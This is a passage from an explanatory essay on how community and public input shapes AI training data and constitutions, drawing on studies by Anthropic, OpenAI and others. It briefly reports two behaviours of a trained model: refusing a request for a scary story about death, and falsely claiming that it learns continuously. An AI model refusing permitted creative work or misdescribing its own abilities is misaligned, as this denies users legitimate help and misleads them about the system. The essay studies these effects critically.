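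The team also found that some labels were correct but the classifier couldn't learn from them. Bhargava and colleagues point out that news reports often leave out a victim's race or Indigenous identity and often misgender trans people. An activist may know from other sources that a victim was Indigenous and label the article accordingly, but the classifier is given only the article, and nothing in the text distinguishes it from a report about a victim who wasn't Indigenous.

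The researchers built new datasets and models for these groups. For killings of women by police, they trained one model on all the articles to recognise police violence, and a second only on articles about police violence to separate feminicides from other police killings. In initial evaluations, the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant articles than the general one, though Bhargava and colleagues give no figure. The system still couldn't reach some Black and Indigenous news outlets, which publish through Facebook or text-message groups, as PDF files, or offline.

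The pilot also shows why a single label may not be enough. One group counted any gender-related killing as "relevant", while another counted only killings of Black women by police. Both groups took part in the design, yet a model that worked for the broader definition failed people who needed the narrower one. Dogan therefore concludes that participatory methods cannot fully prevent such failures.

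### Negotiating the labelling guide

A labelling guide defines the categories labellers use and gives examples. Small groups of researchers and engineers usually write these guides. Gao and colleagues treated theirs as a draft that participants could change. They based it on published guidelines for journalists and on the experience of Helena Suárez Val, a team member who has monitored feminicides in Uruguay for over ten years. The 79 participants came from 35 countries.

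Translating the guide caused a problem immediately. The English version gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this became "crimen pasional", a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women, so the same category now had a much more serious example.

Participants also had different views of good reporting. The draft treated a crime's exact location as an irrelevant detail that exposes the victim, but some participants disagreed, partly because countries document crimes differently. Published guidelines also conflict over victims' names. Some media organisations print them to honour the dead, while Korean outlets typically withhold them to protect families' privacy, and some Indigenous peoples consider naming the dead deeply disrespectful. A single rule on names would treat one community's respectful practice as an error.

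The researchers addressed these disputes in separate Spanish and English workshops, with people sorted into small groups by region, although majority voting would have been quicker. They wanted participants to negotiate what they call a tactical consensus, which is a practical agreement definite enough for the technology in one particular context. Members of the Spanish-speaking workshop, mostly from Latin America, agreed on a working set of categories. Members of the English-speaking workshop, who included people from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder to agree. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that shared feminist commitments reduced friction, so a group whose values conflict more deeply might not reach such an agreement.

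The discussions changed the guide. Participants added to it the use of the passive voice to excuse a perpetrator, which is common in Spanish-language coverage, and extended the task to images. One group discussed reports that mention "machete blows", a detail that carries a social stigma in the Caribbean. A labeller who knew only the dictionary meaning would have had no reason to mark the phrase. The guide already had a category for language that makes people seem foreign or inferior, and it now took account of such details.

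The labelling screen included an "other good practices" option for cases the guide's writers hadn't foreseen. Such an option helps only if someone reviews those cases and revises the categories. Otherwise, a model learns to group very different things together just because the guide didn't cover them. In this project, participants could propose changes on a shared board and in weekly meetings. They also noticed that the dataset contained few examples of good reporting and looked for more.

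Who does the labelling also affects the result. In one session, participants found six problems in an article that a facilitator had already labelled. In another group, a journalist could explain when suspicious-looking wording was standard newsroom practice. After the workshops, 28 people continued labelling at home, completing between 1 and 60 articles each, with an average of 15.5. That is about 430 articles, so a person who labelled 60 supplied around 14% of them. Without a limit or a correction, a model trained on such data would learn most from the people who had the most time to label.

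### What the contributors wanted from the data

Gao and colleagues also recorded why people contributed. Everyone who answered the feedback survey gave "learning about feminist AI" as a primary reason for joining. The researchers intended the dataset to help people imagine, build or evaluate tools for better journalism, and left open whether any of those tools should use AI.

In a brainstorming exercise about a journalist who uses AI to revise an article, participants worried about false information and the "homogenization of stories". One participant hoped that making the data would teach people to read the news critically, so that the AI system "may ultimately be unnecessary". A company that received only the labelled articles could train an automatic editor on them without learning of this hope.

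The paper describes these intentions for the project as a whole. Individual labels carry less information, since a "sensational language" label doesn't show why someone chose it or how sure they were. Gao and colleagues suggest that labelling software should record reasons and confidence, and two participants later proposed studying the disagreements in the data. The researchers are still experimenting with models based on the dataset and have not yet shown that the negotiated categories improve them.

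Participants in the later workshops received $60, or $100 if they also led a group. Those who labelled at home received $40, plus $50 to $150 for larger contributions. The researchers worried that paying by volume would reward productivity over care, but they also didn't want to rely on participants' goodwill. They set the amounts without consulting participants, reasoning that budgets and payment systems left little room for influence.

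### Collecting data in a community's own language

Speakers of smaller languages often have to create data before they can argue about categories. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted software that could transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language. Te Hiku ran a competition in which people recorded themselves reading phrases aloud, as Hao (2022) recounts in *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People*. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had made some 200,000 recordings, or 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source model, which then reached 86% accuracy.

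Because each speaker read a known phrase, the text served as the label and nobody had to transcribe the recording. But if a speaker misread the phrase, the recording was mislabelled unless a fluent listener caught the mistake. Reading aloud also differs from conversation, where people hesitate, interrupt each other and switch languages. The result shows that a trusted local organisation can gather speech quickly, but a single accuracy figure doesn't measure how well the model handles different dialects or age groups.

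Dialect matters for text as well. KVINFO's *Preventing Hate Online* (2026) describes a tool for detecting gendered hate speech in Egyptian Arabic. Four organisations, including the Jordan Open Source Association, began the project in 2025 and drew on an earlier pilot in Jordan, but they still carried out labelling and expert focus groups for the Egyptian dialect. According to Ars Electronica's *Honorary Mention*, Data Against Feminicide has likewise extended its work, holding labelling workshops with five Brazilian human rights organisations and starting to design a Swahili model with a group in Kenya.

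### Turning a remark into a training conversation

Datasets for chatbots often contain whole conversations. The invented remark from the domestic-abuse workshop was "Don't just tell me to leave. First ask whether it is safe for me to be reading this." It could become a conversation in which a user describes a controlling partner and the chatbot asks whether it is safe to read this now. The reply's labels might be "asks about safety first: yes" and "gives advice before the user answers: no". If the user ignores the question and asks where to sleep tonight, the remark doesn't cover what the chatbot should do. Whoever writes the next reply must choose whether the chatbot asks again, gives brief information that would look harmless to someone else, or answers in full.

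### Multiplying examples with a model

A workshop may produce a few dozen such conversations, while a builder may want thousands. In synthetic expansion, the builder shows some of the community's examples to a language model and asks for more of the same kind. A program removes near-duplicates and obvious failures, and the builder trains on the rest, often together with the originals.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the method in *Self-Instruct*. They started with 175 tasks that they and their colleagues had written. In each round they showed GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, six of these tasks and two that the model had written, and asked for new ones. This produced about 52,000 instructions. An expert reviewed 200 of them and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had a correct and acceptable answer. Training GPT-3 on the data still made it much better at following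 instructions. A current model would probably make fewer errors, but the result is still a warning that a dataset can improve a model while containing many bad examples.

Plausible additions are harder to find than outright errors. For example, the group of wheelchair users who want a travel assistant to mention steps before distance might write ten sample conversations, which a model expands to 10,000 by inventing travellers, destinations and replies. The group's own conversations are then a thousandth of the data. The model might give most of the travellers a companion who can lift the chair, or begin every reply with sympathy. Neither detail came from the group, but the assistant trained on this data can learn both because they appear in thousands of conversations.

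Synthetic expansion may also remove rare views. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained a series of language models, each on text that the previous one had written. Unusual content disappeared first, and the text later degenerated. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original human text in every round. The experiment exaggerates the danger because most synthetic expansion involves only one round. Neither it nor *Self-Instruct* used examples from a community, so the evidence that expansion distorts community input is indirect.

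The method is still useful because it can supply many phrasings of the same request, so that a model doesn't depend on the exact words of ten people. It can also spare survivors from writing hundreds of distressing scenes. Gao and colleagues' participants found even labelling such material emotionally heavy. But not every task needs expansion. The feminicide classifiers were useful to several groups after training on about 400 articles per language.

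A builder who expands a dataset can mark whether a person or a model wrote each row, and record which original examples each generated row was based on. Community members can then review a sample of the generated rows and reject additions they never intended. They will find it easier to notice an invented companion in twenty conversations than to work out, after training, why the travel assistant assumes everyone has one.

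## From public statements to a written constitution

A constitution puts into words the rule that a labelled dataset leaves unstated behind its examples. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this makes a model's values much easier for the public to understand and debate than they are when developers train it on the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, tried to have the public write such rules. They collected statements from about a thousand Americans, edited them into a constitution and trained a chatbot on it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) say they believe it was the first language model trained on principles that a public had supplied collectively. The model is long obsolete, but the researchers published the constitution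 and many of their edits, so readers can still trace what happened to the statements.

| Stage | What remained | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | Participants |
| Moderation | 275 statements | Researchers |
| Selection | Statements containing 95 distinct ideas | Participants' votes, with a cut-off that researchers chose |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | Researchers |

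### Collecting the statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race because they depended on the company's demographic tools. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. The filter excluded people who knew little about chatbots but might still have to deal with one.

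Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. They couldn't discuss a statement or ask its writer what it meant. In this version, each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Together they cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is the number of votes divided by the number of statements.)

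The first voters needed something to vote on, so the researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution. In the published lists, at least nine of the seeds, including five of those seven, have a close counterpart in the final constitution. For example, "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" became "Choose the response that least endorses torture, slavery, or cruelty." Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, because participants added so many statements of their own, but this overlap suggests a larger influence. Participants voted for these ideas, but nobody knows how many they would have raised unprompted.

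### Removing three-quarters of the statements

The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where possible, they rewrote a statement instead of removing it. For instance, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." The paper doesn't report how many of the 852 missing statements fell into each category, so readers can't tell how many were original ideas rather than duplicates of statements that were kept.

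The researchers counted some clear requests as irrelevant because training on a constitution couldn't satisfy them. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, and "The AI should be up to date with all current events" because a new principle can't supply news. Both decisions made sense for a training experiment in 2023. But a person who wants an AI system to report crimes is asking for something a company could choose to build, and the process kept only statements that could work as training principles. What counts as irrelevant also changes with the technology, since a chatbot with web search can follow current events.

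### Scoring agreement across groups

The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that multiplies a statement's agreement rates across opinion groups. Polis finds these groups from the votes. It places each participant on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. In this project it found two. For a statement s and opinion groups g, the score is

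GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s),

where P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with s, and ∏ means that the probabilities for all the groups are multiplied together. A score of 1 means that everyone agrees. A score of 0 means that at least one group contains nobody who does.

Suppose the two groups are equal in size and vote on two statements. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723.

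| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Overall agreement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 76% | 85.5% | 0.95 × 0.76 = 0.722 | Fails |
| 86% | 85% | 85.5% | 0.86 × 0.85 = 0.731 | Passes |

Overall support is identical, but the score favours the statement whose support is more even. If m is the average agreement rate and each group lies a distance d from it, the score is

(m + d)(m − d) = m² − d².

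Any gap between the groups therefore lowers the score, which cannot exceed m². The square root of 0.723 is about 0.85, so even a statement that both groups supported equally needed about 85% agreement. Neither group's rate could fall below 72.3%, because the other's can't exceed 100%.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The high threshold partly answers this, since a bare majority could not get a statement into the constitution. But the score protects only the groups the clustering finds. If 30 people in a group of 500 object to a statement, they can lower that group's agreement by at most six percentage points. With everyone else in the group in favour and 90% support in the other group, the statement scores 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846 and passes easily. Those 30 people might be the only participants the rule would harm, but their votes would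 count the same as objections from 30 people with little at stake.

The score also removes subjects on which the groups disagree. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed, so the constitution gives no guidance on how to balance individual liberty against the common good. Other statements, such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should not give advice", failed because few people in either group liked them.

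Statements passed more easily when nobody had to give anything up to support them. The final constitution includes principles in favour of the response that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or "more convenient". These are hard to oppose but give a model little guidance. Huang and colleagues found low polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides, but they acknowledge that people may accept a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. The researchers showed participants no examples of a model's behaviour but recommend doing so in future projects. OpenAI later asked people to judge specific responses.

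### A cut-off from the developer's own document

Group-aware consensus ranks statements but doesn't determine how many to keep. To decide, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which they call the Standard constitution. It had 95, so they took the public's highest-scoring statements until those also contained 95 ideas. The threshold of 0.723 was the score at which they stopped.

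The researchers kept the public constitution similar in length and density to one that had already worked with Anthropic's training algorithms, which they didn't plan to modify. This made training less likely to fail and the two models easier to compare.

Because of this choice, the length of a company document determined how much public input was kept. A shorter document would have raised the threshold even if participants had voted the same way. The median statement scored 0.70, so many of the rejected statements still had broad support. For example, one with 84% agreement in both groups would have scored 0.706 and missed the cut. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and giving higher-scoring ones more weight in training. They acknowledge that the threshold had no "true" reference point.

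### Merging similar statements

Many of the selected statements overlapped, so three researchers independently grouped and combined them, then resolved their differences by consensus. They wanted to avoid giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing one another's versions. In one case, they merged a request for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with a request for help "in an honest manner", losing very little. The merged statement says that the AI should answer users' questions as thoughtfully, truthfully and honestly as it can.

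Other merges lost more. One participant wrote that the AI "should show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion" and should always stick with facts. The researchers combined this with a request to state "only proven facts" and produced "The AI should stick with facts over opinion", which omits both the concern for all and the requirement of proof. They also changed a request for balance between both sides of the political spectrum to balance between "all sides of a situation", which is broader and no longer mentions politics.

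Publishing these groupings lets outsiders check them, but the record contains a mistake. In the row on diversity, the list of original statements repeats two requests that a chatbot ask for clarification, while the merged statement beside them is about accepting people of different races, ages and religions. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper which statements the diversity principle came from.

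### Turning statements into choices

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 resulting principles beside the 58 in the company's own constitution. Huang and colleagues found that about half the concepts overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on accessibility and on objectivity and impartiality, which STELA's focus groups had also wanted. It also described good behaviour more often than it prohibited bad behaviour.

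Participants wrote statements such as "AI should be respectful" because they found that form clearer. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, normally needs instructions for choosing between two responses, so the researchers put each statement into a template with as few changes as possible. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

Even this small edit turns a standard into a comparison. Two insulting responses would both fail the standard "AI should be respectful", but one of them would still be preferred under the reworded principle. The rule that the AI should never sexually harass users likewise became a preference for the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This version also depends on how users perceive the response.

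Details of timing are also easy to lose. After merging, one statement required the AI to identify itself as an AI "immediately", but the final principle favours the response that "most identifies" itself as coming from an AI, with no mention of timing.

The invented remark from the domestic-abuse workshop, "Don't just tell me to leave. First ask whether it is safe for me to be reading this," might become the principle "Choose the response that most checks whether it is safe for the user to be reading, and that least tells the user to leave." The principle keeps the safety question but not the order, so a response could give advice first and check afterwards. It also drops the word "just", so it favours a response that never mentions leaving, and it omits the implied reason for the question.

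### From a principle to training comparisons

A constitution changes a model only through the training material that developers make with it. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, published the details of a small version of Constitutional AI, which closely follows Anthropic's original method:

1. A model answers a set of prompts, many of them written to provoke harmful responses.
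2. For each answer, a program picks one principle at random. A model criticises the answer in light of that principle and then rewrites it.
3. The researchers train a model on the prompts and the rewritten answers.
4. The newly trained model writes two answers to each of a further set of prompts.
5. A model judge receives both answers and one randomly chosen principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its choice becomes a preference label.
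6. The researchers train the model to favour the preferred answers.

In the last step of its original method, Anthropic used the labels to build a reward signal and trained the model to increase it. Bell and colleagues instead used direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Because principles are chosen at random, merging statements affects how often a subject comes up. Huang and colleagues left all the principles unweighted, so "Choose the response that is most creative" comes up as often as a principle against causing harm. A subject split into several principles comes up more often, and nobody voted on the resulting proportions. The researchers turned 13 statements on reliability and honesty into eight principles, which together account for about one draw in nine. Three statements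 about people with disabilities became a single principle, or one draw in 75.

A principle also needs prompts to which it is relevant. Bell and colleagues used 4,000 prompts for their comparisons. Divided among 75 principles, that would be about 53 comparisons each, many of them on prompts to which the principle is irrelevant. For example, two answers to a request for help with a burglary will rarely differ in how accessible they are to a disabled user. Huang and colleagues used the same set of harmful prompts for both constitutions and acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better.

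They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. One principle favours the response most likely to go along with the conversation "without filter", while others favour the least toxic or least scary response. The judge is given one principle at a time and doesn't have to reconcile them, so the trained model's balance between them depends on the combined effect of thousands of separate comparisons.

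### Results for the two models

The researchers trained one model on the Public constitution and another on the Standard constitution, keeping the other data, settings and random seeds the same. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the Public model and 72.4% for the Standard model) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

The models differed more on a bias test called BBQ, which includes questions that the supplied context doesn't answer and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype instead. The Public model had a lower bias score in all nine social categories, including age, race and religion. The drop was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain this, but they didn't test the explanation by training another model without that principle.

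Another test, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. The Public model matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the Standard model did. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. People may want a chatbot to keep out of politics even though they have political opinions, so a match with a population's opinions is a poor measure of whether a model behaves as that population asked.

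Human raters also talked to two models at a time and chose the response they preferred at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The Public model scored 6 on helpfulness and the Standard model scored 8, which is not a significant difference.

The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the second set of scores, 0 for the Public model and 22 for the Standard model. They are labeled "harmfulness" in a table and harmlessness in the text, and the next sentence concludes that people found the Standard model slightly more helpful. The description of the method supports harmlessness, which would mean people slightly preferred the Standard model, trained on Anthropic's constitution. If the table's label is right, they slightly preferred the Public model. The difference is small either way, because a gap of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning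 about 53% of comparisons.

CIP called the project a success, citing the lower bias and the equal performance elsewhere. Those are good results, but they don't show that the model did what the participants asked. Huang and colleagues define alignment with public input as behaviour consistent with the public's preferences, and they admit they had no direct measure of it. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle in its constitution.

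The researchers looked for signs of the principles in individual answers, using prompts that two of them had written to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model said it had no view. This fits the public's wish for factual answers. The researchers also asked whether the models agreed with a principle against giving information without high confidence, though a model that endorses a rule may still break it. The Public model first agreed, but then argued that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency.

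Some principles affected the model's answers in ways their supporters may not have wanted. The Public model refused a request for a very scary story about death, which the researchers link to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." Whoever proposed that rule may have been thinking of threatening chatbots rather than ghost stories, but Polis recorded only the statement, not the reason for it. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and said it was designed to learn continuously. The Standard model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training. The researchers connect the Public model's answer to a principle favouring responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". That principle rewards a claim to improve whether or not the claim is true, and the several principles on honesty didn't prevent the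 false answer.

### Principles from choices or from reasons

Researchers can also derive a constitution from preference labels instead of writing rules in the abstract. In Findeis and colleagues' method, inverse constitutional AI, a language model suggests principles that could explain why people preferred one response to another. A program then groups similar suggestions and keeps those that best predict the choices in the whole dataset.

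One choice can have many explanations. Bell and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase the concern in English. The other is longer and asks what the two strange words mean. The labeller preferred the second, and an observer might conclude that people like detail. But the reason the labeller wrote down was that the first response sounded snarky and dismissive.

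Grounded Constitutional AI, which Bell and colleagues introduced, uses such written reasons. A language model turns each one into a general principle, a program groups similar principles, and the model summarises the most central ones in each group. Another model then applies each summary to the original pairs of responses, and the researchers calculate

score = correct predictions ÷ (relevant comparisons + 9).

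Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that are rarely relevant. A principle that applies to only ten comparisons and predicts all of them correctly scores 10/19, or 0.53. One that applies to 1,000 and predicts 60% correctly scores 600/1,009, or 0.59, and ranks higher. This guards against flukes, but it also lowers the score of rules for rare but dangerous situations.

Partly for this reason, Bell and colleagues added a second source, a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. Safety concerns appeared in 10.7% of these descriptions but only 2.5% of the reasons people gave for choosing between responses. People who compare ordinary answers from a well-behaved model rarely have reason to mention safety. The final constitution includes five principles from each source.

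A language model also split the survey answers into separate principles, and in one of the paper's examples, this step dropped part of an answer. The participant had asked for friendliness, no vile or unethical responses, memory of past conversations, and constant respect. The three resulting principles omit respect.

Bell and colleagues compared their grounded constitution with one they made by the inverse method. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the grounded version for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. When another 50 people rated individual principles without seeing the full lists, the grounded version no longer had an advantage. The clearest difference, on fairness, favoured the inverse method. People seem to judge a constitution partly by what it covers as a whole, so they won't necessarily approve of a list even if they approve of each rule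 in it.

The researchers also trained a small model on each constitution. The two models scored nearly the same on general knowledge and bias, whereas Huang and colleagues' models had differed on bias. But when the researchers gave the models 100 harmful prompts, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's responses and 37% of the other model's.

These results don't isolate the value of written reasons, because the grounded constitution also drew on the survey. The survey alone might account for much of the improvement in safety. Bell and colleagues describe their method's output as a candidate constitution that the people concerned should discuss and ratify. They don't claim that the method can replace a vote, because its scores measure how well a principle predicts choices or how closely similar statements cluster, and the people who supplied the data never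 see the finished principles.

### Anthropic's current constitution

Anthropic relied on lists in 2023, but its constitution of January 2026 is a long prose document that explains the company's reasons as well as its rules. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that, to use good judgment in new situations, models need to understand why Anthropic wants certain behaviour.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give an example of how training on an unexplained rule might go wrong. Suppose developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might learn more broadly that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person. They present this as their current understanding, not a proven result. If they are right, a community's rule needs to come with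 its reason, because a model trained on the rule alone may generalise it in ways the community never intended. A prose document has much more room for reasons than the "Choose the response that..." template.

The new format hasn't brought more public participation in the writing. Askell and Carlsmith were the lead authors, and the document also credits other Anthropic staff and several Claude models. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named external contributors, including a Catholic priest and a Catholic bishop. The company expects to consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields for future versions.

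Anthropic's announcement mentions no public vote, survey or workshop. Ideas from the 2023 project may have influenced the writers, but the announcement doesn't link any part of the document to what those 1,002 people said. Anthropic hopes that an outside community will develop to critique documents like this one. It can accept or ignore those critiques, whereas participants in 2023 knew that enough votes could put a statement into the constitution.

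## From judgments on examples to changes in a company's specification

Participants in Anthropic's 2023 project voted on rules without seeing examples. OpenAI already had a specification, the Model Spec, so it instead asked people to judge individual responses, compared their judgments with what the document required, and used the differences to amend it. *Collective alignment* (2025), named after OpenAI's research into how a wide range of people want its models to behave, reports the results.

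### Judging responses instead of rules

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, about a third in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which implies roughly 5,000 to 20,000 rankings in total.

OpenAI chose prompts on which people could reasonably disagree. One, which Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces, asked for a "steamy novella" about honeymooners in Santorini and permitted explicit language. For every prompt, OpenAI generated three responses to cover different realistic opinions about the best answer, and a fourth with its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four responses and wrote down their reasons. They also scored criteria that OpenAI had prepared and added their own.

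Concrete cases can prevent some of the misunderstandings that abstract rules can cause. People who voted for the "least scary" principle could overlook its effect on ghost stories, which someone who has to rank four of them won't do. But participants could react only to the prompts they were shown, so anyone whose main concern never came up had little opportunity to raise it. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

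### A model that ranks by the written rules

To compare the participants' rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI needed a ranking of the same responses based on the document. It therefore built the Model Spec Ranker from a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The ranker receives the Model Spec, a prompt and the four responses, and ranks the responses according to that document.

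OpenAI staff who knew what each rule was supposed to mean could have done this more reliably, but proposing rules this way takes hundreds of thousands of rankings, far more than they could produce.

When GPT-5 Thinking ranked the responses, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. OpenAI refers to "pairwise preferences" when discussing the study's limits, which suggests that it counted agreement on pairs of responses. Four responses make six pairs. If a participant orders them A, B, C, D and the ranker orders them A, C, B, D, they agree on every pair except B and C, or 83% of the pairs. Two random orders would agree on half the pairs on average, so 80% would be well above chance on this measure.

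OpenAI also calculated agreement for separate sections of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking rated each conversation's relevance to a section from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only those rated 5. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

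### What 80% agreement can show

GPT-5 ranked the responses to these prompts according to its reading of the Model Spec, and usually put them in the same order as the participants did. The participants judged the responses and never considered the rules, so this agreement doesn't mean that they approved of the Model Spec.

The figure also doesn't measure how much of the agreement came from the document. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on human preference data, so it might rank a clear, honest answer highly whatever specification it received. OpenAI says this training probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the rules. Researchers could test this by having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec. If agreement fell from 80% to 60%, the text would clearly matter, but if it fell only to 79%, the earlier training would explain nearly all of the result.

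Even a ranker without such training would have to interpret vague rules. OpenAI gives the example of an instruction to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". If a user asked for a one-sided essay, one reader of that rule might rank the most forceful version first, while another might prefer a version that mentions the opposing case. A different model could therefore produce different rankings from the same document.

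Separate evidence suggests that OpenAI's models apply the company's rules imperfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) tested how well models follow their makers' specifications, using each company's own model as the judge. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. That score measures how well the model follows the rules, so its closeness to the 80% is a coincidence. A model may also be better at judging by a rule than at following it. Still, political content is where the ranker and the participants diverged, and some of that gap could be the ranker's error.

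An average also hides who disagreed. If four-fifths of the participants agreed with the ranker 90% of the time and the rest agreed 40% of the time, the average would be

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

An average agreement rate of 80% could result from everyone agreeing 80% of the time, or from four-fifths of people always agreeing and one-fifth never agreeing. The difference would matter a great deal if the dissatisfied fifth shared a country or a religion.

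### Two ways to infer a rule

OpenAI still had to work out which rules would produce the participants' rankings. It tried two methods and focused on the cases where participants' rankings differed most from the ranker's.

It called one method the fully automated loop:

1. A reasoning model examines the disagreements and the participants' written reasons.
2. It proposes a change to the Model Spec.
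3. The Model Spec Ranker ranks the responses again, using the amended text.
4. The loop selects the change if agreement with participants improves.

If A(S) is the agreement rate when the ranker uses specification S, and S′ is the amended specification, the loop selects changes for which

A(S′) > A(S).

In one version, OpenAI gave the reasoning model large batches of conversations to let it find broad patterns. In another, OpenAI gave it one conversation at a time to let it consider subtler problems. The two versions produced many of the same proposals.

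This test tends to favour majorities. Suppose 60% of participants prefer response A to response B, and everyone counts equally. A specification that leads the ranker to put A first gets 60% agreement on that pair, and one that leads it to put B first gets 40%. The loop will favour A however strongly the other participants object. If opinion is evenly split, no amendment can improve agreement on the pair, so the pair gives no reason to change the specification. Group-aware consensus, the score used in the Anthropic project, at least required support from each opinion group. OpenAI says it concentrated on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreements for future research.

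In the other method, which OpenAI called the human-first loop, a researcher reviewed the participants' preferences as a whole and proposed amendments. A reasoning model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or didn't address the intent behind each amendment. The automated loop instead selected its proposals by how well they matched the participants' rankings.

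In one conversation that involved indirectly expressed suicidal intent, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise the intent, but the automated loop missed this. The Model Spec of October 2025 gives an example of such a signal, in which a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. Most people would notice the danger. One conversation can't show that researchers are generally better at this work, but it suggests that selection by average agreement can miss rare but serious cases, as automated coding can.

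OpenAI found that the researcher could reason more creatively, but it doesn't expect that method to work as the number of participants grows. Neither method determines how far a rule should extend beyond the case that prompted it, a judgment that OpenAI says "is not an exact science".

Suppose a participant ranks four replies to someone with a violent partner. Three advise leaving at once, and the participant ranks them below the fourth, which asks about safety and waits for an answer. The participant's written reason is, "Don't just tell me to leave. First ask whether it is safe for me to be reading this." The ranking alone could support a rule to check that the person can read safely before giving advice about abuse, a rule never to advise leaving a partner, or a rule to ask a question before giving advice in any dangerous situation. All three rules would put the same reply first, so choosing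 among them requires other cases or the participant's written reason.

### Internal review

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. A proposal was a clarification if what participants wanted already fit the Model Spec's principles but the wording was unclear, and a change of principle if what they wanted conflicted with those principles.

The Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI said it would be less willing to adopt changes to rules at higher levels, especially the top one, then called "platform", which developers and users can't override. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rules on political manipulation and erotica among the platform rules of an earlier version. Some of the participants' clearest disagreements were therefore with rules that OpenAI was least willing to change.

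Reviewers considered the proposals alongside safety policy and product changes already under way. They also asked about risks the rankings couldn't reveal, such as whether a more permissive rule would enable large-scale manipulation and whether the model could reliably infer a user's intent. The research team revised the proposals by hand throughout these discussions.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which any employee may propose a change and staff from many parts of the company approve the final update. OpenAI calls much of this writing "translation", meaning simplifying and organising existing work without losing its intent. When that intent comes from members of the public, company reviewers can't confirm on their own that the text preserves it.

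OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, gives the text of one adopted change and the reasons for rejecting two others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same three decisions. The table compares these decisions with the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October, two months after the study.

| Proposal | Decision | Stated reason | Model Spec of October 2025 |
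|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience on any political subject | Adopted | The change clarifies an existing rule. | The new wording appears. |
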